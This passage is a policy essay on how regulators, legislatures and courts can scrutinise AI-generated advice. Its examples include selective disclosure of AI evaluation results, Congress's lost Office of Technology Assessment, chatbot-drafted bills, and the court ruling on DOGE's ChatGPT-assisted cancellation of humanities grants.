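Employees can reveal what a company has noticed and kept quiet, as Boeing's could have done over the 737 MAX. An employee who passed the private August risk report to a regulator would have revealed the difference between the two versions nearly three months before METR did. The California law mainly protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer in another team may see the problem first and have less protection. Staff can also lose a lot of money by speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company.

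### When the company chooses the evidence

*Information capture* happens when a regulated firm gains influence over a regulator by controlling the information the regulator sees. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term in 2010 to describe firms giving an agency more material than it can read. A firm can also gain influence by leaving information out, and neither method requires a false statement.

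Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that shows up in half of all tests. If a regulator chose five tests and saw every result, the model would pass all five only about 3 per cent of the time. But if the company ran ten tests and chose which five to show the regulator, it could show five passes about 62 per cent of the time, and the regulator could not tell from those results that others had been left out.

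The simplest remedy is for the regulator to agree on the tests with the company in advance and require it to hand over every result. A company could still run private trials first to find out which tests its model passes, so the regulator should also choose some tests itself and keep them secret until they are run.

A more ambitious remedy is to put supervisors inside the company permanently. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the officials who work inside banks. Gyges objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. A law could solve that problem by giving the evaluators a right to enter and paying them from a levy on all developers. They might still miss what mattered, as German banks understated their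 risks under supervisors with full legal powers.

METR's assessment took only about 27 weeks of one person's time. Repeating it every three months at five companies would take about 12 full-time staff, not counting the time of the companies' own employees. Finding 12 people who understand this research and would rather inspect AI companies than work for them would be harder than paying them. They may also come from a small circle. METR already partners with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so a government that wants a second opinion on METR's work might get it from people METR has advised.

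Secrecy is a stronger objection because the most useful evidence may also be the most valuable to competitors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of an earlier jump in its models' abilities. The company had interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that they made the advance without significant help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence and the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

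That is a good reason not to publish such evidence, but a weaker one for keeping it from a regulator. Byrne (2026) made this point in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, his reply to White for the Commons committee, which asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Tax inspectors and bank supervisors see commercial secrets every day. Not every assessment needs heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of the risk that AI agents would operate outside human control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The evaluators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

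Security is a more serious worry than embarrassment or lost profits. Each person who learns how to speed up AI research is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. Governments also have their own reasons to want faster AI progress, and a defence ministry that learned the method might use it.

Regulators can reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive files on the company's premises and taking no copies away. METR's work suggests that supervisors could learn a lot without handling an unreleased model. But they would then rely on the company to show them the complete files, so they would need the power to search its records themselves and to question the staff who wrote them.

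## What can a legislature do about advice its members do not understand?

Supervisors can search a company's records only if a legislature gives them that power. The legislators who write such laws usually know less about AI than the supervisors do, and they take AI advice themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Tommy Tuberville, a senator from Alabama, talks to ChatGPT on long drives about the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Tuberville conceded that you can't know whether its answers are entirely correct, but thought they "put you on the right path", which is hard to check if you can't judge the answers.

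### Patrols and alarms

Long before AI, legislators knew less than the agencies they supervised. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways Congress deals with this. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, then waits for someone to complain.

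Legislators prefer alarms because other people pay for the monitoring and members get credit for solving a problem their voters care about, according to Magazinnik's lecture slides in *Introduction to the American Political Process*. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress can keep agencies accountable even if it rarely inspects them.

Subtly wrong AI advice may go unnoticed. Suppose a system advises a ministry to set the limit for a pesticide slightly too high, and as a result 9,040 people a year get a cancer instead of 9,000. None of the additional 40 can tell that the advice harmed them. If the limit is too low, farmers will notice their losses and complain within a season.

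*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021), citing work by Canice Prendergast, discusses a bias in the complaints people make about officials. People complain when an official refuses them a benefit, but not when an official grants one by mistake. If an AI system wrongly refuses 1,000 people and wrongly pays another 1,000, a legislature might hear from 300 of the first group and almost none of the second. It would conclude that the system is too strict, even though the system makes both errors equally often.

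Legislators also need to be able to check a complaint. In Cameron and Gordon's analysis, an election challenger's warnings about an incumbent can be very informative only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Chris Rudge's complaint about Deloitte's report met this condition because anybody could look up the references, but the subpostmasters' complaints about Horizon did not.

Some complaints are credible because they take effort. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) identifies the difficulty of raising an alarm as one factor in whether legislators can learn from oversight. A chatbot can now write a plausible 20-page technical objection in a minute, so a long letter no longer shows that the sender made much effort.

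A committee could find mistakes that nobody complains about by paying specialists to redo a random sample of decisions that officials made on AI advice. If 3 per cent of the decisions are wrong and the specialists recognise every mistake, a sample of 100 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. This method works for benefit claims, but not for forecasts of how a foreign crowd will behave.

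### Why legislatures let committees specialise

Most legislatures divide the work of learning about policy among committees. In the late nineteenth century, the US House of Representatives increasingly barred members outside a committee from amending that committee's bills. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, asked why a majority would limit its own power this way.

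The earlier flood-defence example illustrates their answer if a parliament replaces the treasury and a committee replaces the agency. The committee wants to spend £50 million more than the region needs. If parliament can change the bill however it likes (an *open rule*), the committee's advice can be no more precise than the agency's was, so the committee has little reason to spend months finding out the true figure.

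Now suppose parliament is under a *closed rule*, so it must either accept the committee's bill or leave the region with no defences. Unless the need is small, the committee will propose exactly what it wants, and parliament will accept because the alternative is worse. Parliament then overspends by £50 million, the same amount the treasury would have overspent by letting the agency decide, but the committee now has a reason to do the research. Gilligan and Krehbiel found that restricting amendments benefits the whole legislature as long as the committee's preferences are not extremely different from the legislature's and the research is not too expensive.

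A closed rule, which bars amendments to a bill, works because it rewards the drafters' research with influence over the law. A promise not to amend its draft will not make a language model study a subject harder. A legislature that passes AI-written bills unamended because nobody can amend them therefore accepts the drawback of a closed rule without getting its main benefit.

A legislature can get better advice from committees with opposed interests, since each can expose the other's exaggerations. Krishna and Morgan, in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, showed that a legislature advised by two such committees can in theory make a fully informed decision under an open rule. It can't do so under any of the rules they studied if both committees are biased in the same direction. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which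 two biased advisers improved the legislature's decisions, though they conveyed less information when their biases were more extreme.

In these theories, the advisers know the facts and may hide them. If two committee members got the same wrong number from the same chatbot, they could argue at length about what to do, and neither would discover the error.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

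In 1972, Congress created its own office for questions like these, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, the office produced about 750 reports, some of which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. When it closed in 1995, it had about 140 full-time staff and an annual budget of $22 million, or about $45 million in today's money.

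The heads of congressional committees requested the reports, and a board of a dozen legislators, split evenly between the parties, approved them. For a major study, the staff assembled a panel of outside specialists and interested parties, and sent drafts to other experts for review. The reports usually set out several options and their likely effects without recommending one. This made it harder to accuse the office of taking sides, but it was less helpful to members who wanted an answer.

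In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the research on polygraphs, or lie detectors, whose results employers and officials could not check for themselves. It found little evidence that polygraphs worked for screening employees. Members of Congress could not have reviewed that research on their own, but they could understand the conclusion. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors.

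Republicans won the House in 1994 after 40 years in the minority. Under Speaker Newt Gingrich, they closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by removing its funding, to show that they would cut Congress's own spending first. Critics said that OTA's major reports could take two years, often too long to affect a vote, and that other bodies could do the work. Some Republicans also resented its sceptical reports on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, called the closure a blow for "ignorance, bias, and deference to private industry". However, Moran writes for an advocacy group, and the complaint about slow reports was fair.

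Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* lists attempts to fund it or to pass new legislation in most Congresses since 2001. The House included $6 million for OTA in its draft budget for 2020, but the Senate took it out. Thirty-four House Democrats asked for the same amount in May 2025, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

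Part of OTA's work has passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. In 2019 the GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. The team answers to the head of the GAO, whereas OTA answered to a board of legislators. The rest of Congress's expertise has shrunk. Noveck (2025) testified that committee staffs are about 40 per cent smaller than in 1980, and that in-house expertise at the GAO, the Congressional Budget Office and the Congressional Research Service has fallen by 45 per cent since the mid-1970s.

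Germany has kept its equivalent, the Bundestag's technology assessment office, which was founded in 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and the parliamentary groups agree on its topics. Transformer reports that the office published a study of generative AI six months after the launch of ChatGPT, so a body of this kind need not take two years to produce a study. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, mostly writes briefings of about four pages, which outside experts review. Its board includes scientists and members of both Houses.

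Both offices can be small partly because civil servants in the ministries draft most of the important bills. Congress drafts its own, so it probably needs more help than either parliament.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, published two draft bills and invited members to sponsor them. The commission's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) describes the first, which would make the GAO's technology team permanent in law and give it $13.4 million a year for ten years. The team's director and the head of the GAO would have to report on how effective the team had been before the ten years ended.

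The second would create an office under a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026). The office would answer questions from any committee or member and help committees recruit specialists. The leaders of the two chambers would choose the advisor from six candidates, three from the GAO's team and three from the Congressional Research Service.

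The office's independence looks weak, since either chamber could dismiss the advisor alone. Technology industry leaders would contribute to its monthly briefings. The office could also use unpaid staff, and the draft doesn't specify who else may pay them.

Cost is a weak reason to reject either plan. Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, about twice what the first bill would give the GAO's team each year. But Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks that a modern OTA would cost closer to $100 million a year and that it would have to adapt to a Congress in which committees matter less. Kosar noted that voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

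A harder problem is finding staff, because AI companies pay far more than Congress can. Kosar answers that the office wouldn't need leading researchers, only people who know much more than the average legislator. That seems to be enough knowledge to expose a misleading industry briefing, but such people could not have judged METR's redacted evidence on their own.

Sean Gailmard and John Patty's theory of bureaucracy suggests another objection. As Magazinnik summarises it, people who could earn more elsewhere will develop expertise in government only if they can use it to get policies they want. The experts a legislature attracts will therefore have strong policy views. OTA is some evidence against this conclusion, since its analysts worked there for years without any power over policy.

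In 2026 the Library of Congress also asked Congress for $5.4 million for its own AI platform, partly to help the Congressional Research Service prepare briefings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). The service had already tested six models on summaries of about 1,000 bills over two years. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reported that less than 3 per cent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity.

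Some of those models were presumably old by the end of the test, and a summary that fails an exacting standard may still be useful. But the service could give a figure only because it employs people who write such summaries.

### Bills that chatbots wrote

The House's Office of the Legislative Counsel employs lawyers who turn members' ideas into legal text. In August 2026 Politico published interviews with eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, relayed the main finding that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office bills written by Claude and ChatGPT, and that fixing them took the lawyers longer than starting from scratch.

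Wade Ballou, who headed the office until 2024, said that AI would miss whether a sum should be a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant. A $1,000 credit cuts a taxpayer's bill by up to $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction saves $220 for someone in the 22 per cent bracket and $370 for someone in the 37 per cent bracket. Choosing the wrong word could therefore send help meant for poorer families mainly to richer ones.

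Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists two other kinds of mistake. Some drafts defined "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from federal programmes. Others cited earlier laws incorrectly. A clerk could find many of the incorrect citations, but only someone who knows that tribal nations should be included would notice that they are missing.

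The office's lawyers caught these mistakes, but they have little time. Stan cites testimony that in the 2023–24 Congress the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. Even if all 78 of its current lawyers had shared that work, each would have prepared more than one document every working day. The office has hired many lawyers since 2019, but the average experience of its lawyers has fallen by 22 per cent, and 58 per cent of them have served less than ten years. Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying, AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress* adds that the office received 72 per cent more requests in 2025 than in 2023, although AI may account for only part of the increase.

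Nobody has published a count of the AI drafts or their errors. The claim about the extra time came from one anonymous person who had advised the office on AI. A good AI draft might also pass through without anyone knowing that AI wrote it. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) pointed out that congressional staff also got tax terms wrong long before chatbots.

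The biotechnology commission's second draft bill contains a mistake of this type, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Under a heading about appointing the first advisor, it requires congressional leaders to carry out paragraph (2) within 90 days, but paragraph (2) covers removing the advisor, and the appointment is in paragraph (1).

A staffer who writes a bill without AI has to find out what it should do, and Politico's sources said that staff who use AI don't learn the subject as deeply. If a lawyer asks whether the money should be a credit or a grant, the staffer may not know what the member wanted. The office might do better to have the staffer first write a page in their own words about who should get what, and to base the bill on that.

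The office also uses software called the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law and returns an error if it can't determine where a change belongs. This makes its output much easier to rely on than a chatbot's, because the lawyer knows which passages need attention. The software doesn't assess policy choices, such as whether Congress should have chosen a grant.

### Explaining Romanian bills

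Legislators may also ask a chatbot what a bill is for. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six language models the contents of 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked for the most likely official justification. Each model answered five times per proposal, for a total of 450 answers. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the real justification.

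The three best models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness. Three models from Meta averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. All six did best on proposals that followed a familiar pattern, such as putting an EU directive into national law. They did worst on proposals with a particular political origin, such as one that reserved money for a single religious institution. For these, the models gave plausible general reasons instead of the actual ones.

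Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but only 4.09 for getting facts right. Its mistakes included invented article numbers and wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu called this a "competence trap", because well-structured text might discourage a reader from checking the details. They didn't test whether any legislators missed the errors.

The scores are hard to interpret. The judging model never gave less than 3 and tended to give longer answers higher marks. Its scores had almost no correlation with a separate automatic measure of similarity. All six models were well behind the best models of late 2026.

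A more basic problem is that an official justification is what a bill's supporters chose to say in public. Reproducing it perfectly shows that a model can write like the supporters, but does little to help a member decide whether they are right. An opposition member might learn more from where the model's prediction differs from the official text.

### What a committee can demand

A committee with no technical staff can still set conditions for the advice it accepts. It can invite experts who want different outcomes and let them question each other, which is close to what Weber proposed for German deputies. Members who can't follow the argument can ask each expert which fact would change their mind if it proved false. If both sides name the same fact, the committee knows what to investigate. It should also ask where each expert got their figures, in case both used the same model.

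If an adviser promises that a housing bill will lower rents, a legislative committee can ask the adviser to write down by how much, in which cities and by what date. The committee should get this before the vote, so that the adviser can't adjust the prediction to fit the result. Members can later compare the prediction with actual rents, even if none of them could follow the reasoning behind it.

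Asking a chatbot about its uncertainty is useful too, but it will give a confident-looking range for anything. A committee could have its staff ask it the same question 20 times in different words. If the estimated cost of a programme varies from £200 million to £900 million, members know not to rely on any one answer. They learn much less if the estimate is £600 million every time, because a system can repeat the same mistake.

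When a committee has to act on advice it can't judge, it can give the law an expiry date, as the commission proposed for the GAO's team. The date should fall after the predicted results are due, so that members can check the predictions before deciding whether to renew the law. But legislatures often renew laws without much thought, and companies that profit from a law will lobby to keep it. An expiry date also doesn't help with a decision that nobody can reverse, such as a military raid.

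Finally, a committee can require a record of which AI system its advisers and drafters used, what they asked and who relied on the answer. Requiring this in advance is much easier than asking for it afterwards, as the two Democrats who wrote to Trump about Grok had to do. But the rule must not discourage staff from disclosing their use of AI. In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office submitted a summary of an amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded". House rules allowed staff to use AI for this, but the stray words still caused embarrassment. Other offices may have learned to delete such traces before they submit anything.

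## What do courts and official rules require when an agency relies on AI?

The two Democrats who wrote to Trump about Grok could only ask for the transcripts, but a court can order an agency to hand over its records and can cancel a decision if the agency's reasons don't justify it. Judges usually know less about airbags or nuclear waste than the agencies they review, so American courts long ago worked out how to examine decisions they lacked the expertise to make.

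### Checking the reasons

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the US government issued a rule requiring carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts, which it expected to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration dropped the rule in 1981, before it took effect. Carmakers were planning to use automatic belts in nearly all their cars, and occupants could permanently detach most of these belts. The agency said it could no longer be confident that the rule would save many lives.

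The Supreme Court sent the decision back. All nine justices agreed that, even if the agency was right about the belts, it had not explain​ed why it didn't simply require airbags. Five of them also faulted its reasoning about the belts. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. The agency had not considered that automatic belts might save lives because drivers wouldn't bother to detach them.

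This is called *hard-look review*. An agency must examine the relevant evidence and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. It loses if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be a product of expertise. The justices did not need to know engineering to see that the agency had not considered airbags. But the test can't establish that a decision is correct, and an agency that loses may make the same decision again with better reasons.

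Under this test, "the AI system recommended it" would be a poor defence. An agency that dropped a safety rule because of an AI forecast would have to explain what evidence the system used, how well it had predicted similar things before, and why the agency rejected the obvious alternatives. Officials could do this without knowing how the system works internally.

Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the same court had trusted an agency's judgment much more. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), it upheld a rule requiring nuclear licensing boards to assume that buried waste would never leak once the site was sealed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", and the court thought judges should be most deferential to predictions of that kind. The court also gave weight to the commission's admission that the assumption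 was uncertain, and to its overestimates of other releases, which were large enough to leave a margin for error.

An agency could try to defend an AI forecast in the same way. But under *Baltimore Gas*, courts defer to the agency's own expertise. If a company's model made the forecast and nobody at the agency can assess it, the judge has no agency expertise to defer to.

Lower courts have also demanded explanations of much simpler models. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down parts of a rule on lorry drivers' hours because the agency had not let the public comment on how its crash-risk model worked and had not explained some of the model's critical steps. An agency that relied on a language model would have to publish the prompts, answers and test results, and the public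 would learn less from these than from a crash-risk model's published equations.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, a doctrine under which courts had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what statutes mean. They still review agencies' factual findings and policy choices deferentially, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. So a judge doesn't have to defer to an agency that asks a chatbot what "pollutant" means in a statute, but still starts from deference if the agency uses an AI system to predict how far a pollutant will spread. The decision therefore reduced agencies' power over the questions judges are best able to answer, while changing little about how courts treat the questions they can't evaluate.

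### The humanities grants

A federal court in New York examined in detail how officials used a chatbot to justify cancelling grants. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) ruled on the April 2025 cancellation of more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, museums and other bodies.

Panels of experts normally review grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. In early 2025, after Trump ordered agencies to end support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), NEH staff rated existing grants as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection to DEI and related subjects. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government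 before or had experience awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants under headings such as "Craziest Grants".

Fox used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave it each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required an answer of under 120 characters that began with yes or no and included a brief explanation. Fox testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. He also did nothing to keep it from discriminating by race. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

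Almost anything in the humanities relates to diversity if the standard is whether it relates "at all". ChatGPT labelled the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as DEI on the grounds that the work would celebrate the culture of the period. It also labelled as DEI an edition of Roman laws, the digitisation of old Boston Pops broadcasts, and a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments. Its answer about the plastics history gave no clear reason for the label.

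Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify any grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, knew the subject and objected. He did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he could see that some made no sense. In an email on 1 April, he asked Fox to spare the grants whose own "DEI rationale" showed no connection to DEI, but conceded that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent out the cancellation letters under McDonald's name. He had the formal authority to stop the mistakes but could not use it in practice.

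McMahon counted 1,057 grants that were marked as DEI and cancelled for that reason, but did not say how many of them ChatGPT had picked and how many the agency's staff had. DOGE's cancellation lists held about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. If these rough totals cover the same set of grants, about 460 had no DEI mark, and fewer than one in ten of those survived. A "no" from ChatGPT therefore gave a grant little protection. Many grants would probably have been cancelled whatever it answered, and its main contribution may have been to supply a written reason for cancelling them.

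### What the court decided about AI

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

- *Authority*: Congress gave power over these grants to the agency's chairperson. It gave none to DOGE, which had nevertheless made the decisions.
- *Free speech*: the grants paid for private expression, and the government cancelled them because it disliked the views it saw in them or because it associated them with the Biden administration.
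- *Equal protection*: the keyword searches and ChatGPT's explanations singled out grants by race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected traits. ChatGPT marked a project on Chinese American veterans as DEI, for example, but not one for veterans in West Texas.

None of these depends on the use of AI. If Fox had hired students to sort the grants by hand with the same instructions, the government would have lost for the same reasons. When allowing the grantees to sue as a group, McMahon wrote that it did not matter whether the DEI labels were correct, since the label was enough to get a grant cancelled.

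The ruling on AI itself is narrower. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they count as its own under the Constitution. Under this ruling, an agency that acts on an AI system's answer can't avoid responsibility in court by blaming the system.

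McMahon did not decide whether it was arbitrary to cancel grants based on a chatbot's answers when nobody had told it what to look for. That question was part of a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law behind hard-look review. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had suggested that such claims over cancelled grants might have to go to a different court, which handles contract claims for money. McMahon left the claim open because the grantees had already won on other grounds.

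Summaries of the case can obscure the fact that the court left one claim undecided. LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the three grounds without mentioning that claim. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, announced a win on all counts (ACLS 2026). That was true of its own remaining claims, but the undecided claim belonged to a second group of plaintiffs led by the Authors Guild.

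The court also suggests that ChatGPT may have made up reasons to cancel grants because Fox seemed to want them. This is plausible, but nobody tested it. An expert could have given ChatGPT the same grant descriptions with a neutral question and a definition of DEI, then counted how many answers changed.

Hard-look review still mattered in the case because it led the government to disclose more of its records. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none mentioned AI. In December 2025 McMahon, citing *State Farm*, ruled that a court could not tell from these documents whether the agency had examined the relevant evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more, which revealed the use of ChatGPT.

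The final order required the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but not to pay anybody. The equal-protection question is now before the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group. The plaintiffs have separately appealed over offices and programmes that the agency closed. They filed that appeal in August 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, and ACLS gave 29 May 2026 as the date for oral argument. Even if McMahon's ruling survives, it does not bind judges elsewhere unless a higher court adopts its reasoning.

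### A secret score with written warnings

Ten years earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had let judges use a risk score that nobody in the courtroom could examine. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, charges that arose from a drive-by shooting. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. The program's maker treated how it weighed the questions as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the program had calculated it.

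In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the court upheld Loomis's sentence. It noted that he could check the facts about himself that went into the score, and that the judge claimed he would have passed the same sentence without it. But the court ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether somebody goes to prison or for how long. Any report containing a score must also carry written warnings to the judge that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk.

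The warnings are accurate, but it's hard to see how a judge should use them. A judge who reads that a score of 8 out of 10 may be biased still doesn't know whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4, or to ignore it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The court had refused to let the company that made COMPAS file a brief.

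*Loomis* and the humanities ruling are compatible because the courts decided different questions. Loomis objected to a secret method, and the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. The grantees had the prompt and every answer in a spreadsheet, and their objection was about who had made the decision and on what grounds.

A case closer to *Loomis* had the opposite outcome. Houston's school district had used secret software to score teachers on their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The district later settled, and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. This remedy, which the Wisconsin court could also have chosen, did not require the district to publish the company's code.

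### Regulations drafted by chatbots

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations. Staff had heard in a presentation that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. According to ProPublica, the department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that the rules did not need to be perfect, only "good enough".

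The case for doing this is stronger than that remark suggests, because a federal rule can take years to write, much of the text is routine, and people may die while a useful safety rule waits. Critics inside and outside the department doubted that the tool could do the job. Mike Horton, the department's former acting head of AI, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. Bridget Dooling, a law professor, pointed out that producing a lot of words is not the same as making a good decision.

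The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't specify who must draft a regulation, and agencies have long used contractors. It does require the agency to consider the public's comments and give reasons for what it does. AI drafting could weaken judicial review of those reasons. The agency in *State Farm* lost because it hadn't explained why it didn't require airbags. A chatbot could have written that explanation in seconds, along with answers to every comment. A judge looking for gaps would then find none, even if the agency's head had made the decision for other reasons and never read what the chatbot wrote.

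Courts can reject a false explanation. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. But judges question whether an agency's stated reasons are its real ones only in unusual cases, and the challengers in that case had internal emails. Opponents of a rule can at least use the same AI tools as the agency to search a 600-page explanation for misquoted studies and missing alternatives, which used to take a team of lawyers.

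### What the law says about human review

Most official rules on AI rely on a person to catch its mistakes. The most detailed is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, asylum cases and decisions on public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. For some uses of facial recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

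Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. McDonald's experience suggests that authority deserves as much attention as training. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, because a reviewer who lacks the kind of independent information that Allegheny County's hotline staff had can be aware of the bias and still not know which answers are wrong.

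These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will not cover military systems or a minister's questions to a general chatbot.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, with some exceptions. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

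In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies are in a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must also monitor the system, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight and offer those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using any system that didn't, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems.

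An agency could dispute that AI was the "principal basis" for a decision by saying, as Fox did, that a chatbot's answers were only an intermediate step. It would be better to look at how often anyone rejected those answers. Suppose an audit finds that a system gave the wrong answer in 500 of 10,000 cases, and the agency's reviewers overrode it 12 times. Even if all 12 overrides were right, the reviewers caught only 2.4 per cent of the errors, and the system was in effect making the decisions. McMahon drew a similar conclusion from the lack of any case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT. Neither the European Act nor the American memorandum sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

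### Keeping the prompts

A court can make this comparison only if the agency kept a record. The US Federal Records Act covers information in any form that an agency makes or receives while doing public business and that is worth preserving as evidence of its decisions. A conversation with a chatbot can qualify, and the National Archives has told agencies to keep the ones they rely on. A stricter rule gives officials 20 days to copy messages from personal accounts into the official system, but it was written for messages between individuals and does not clearly cover an official who consults a chatbot on their own phone.

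The humanities case could have gone differently without the spreadsheet. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald all used Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, and some messages were lost. McMahon refused to penalise the government, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit. A plaintiff whose whole case depends on a deleted chat would be in a much worse position.

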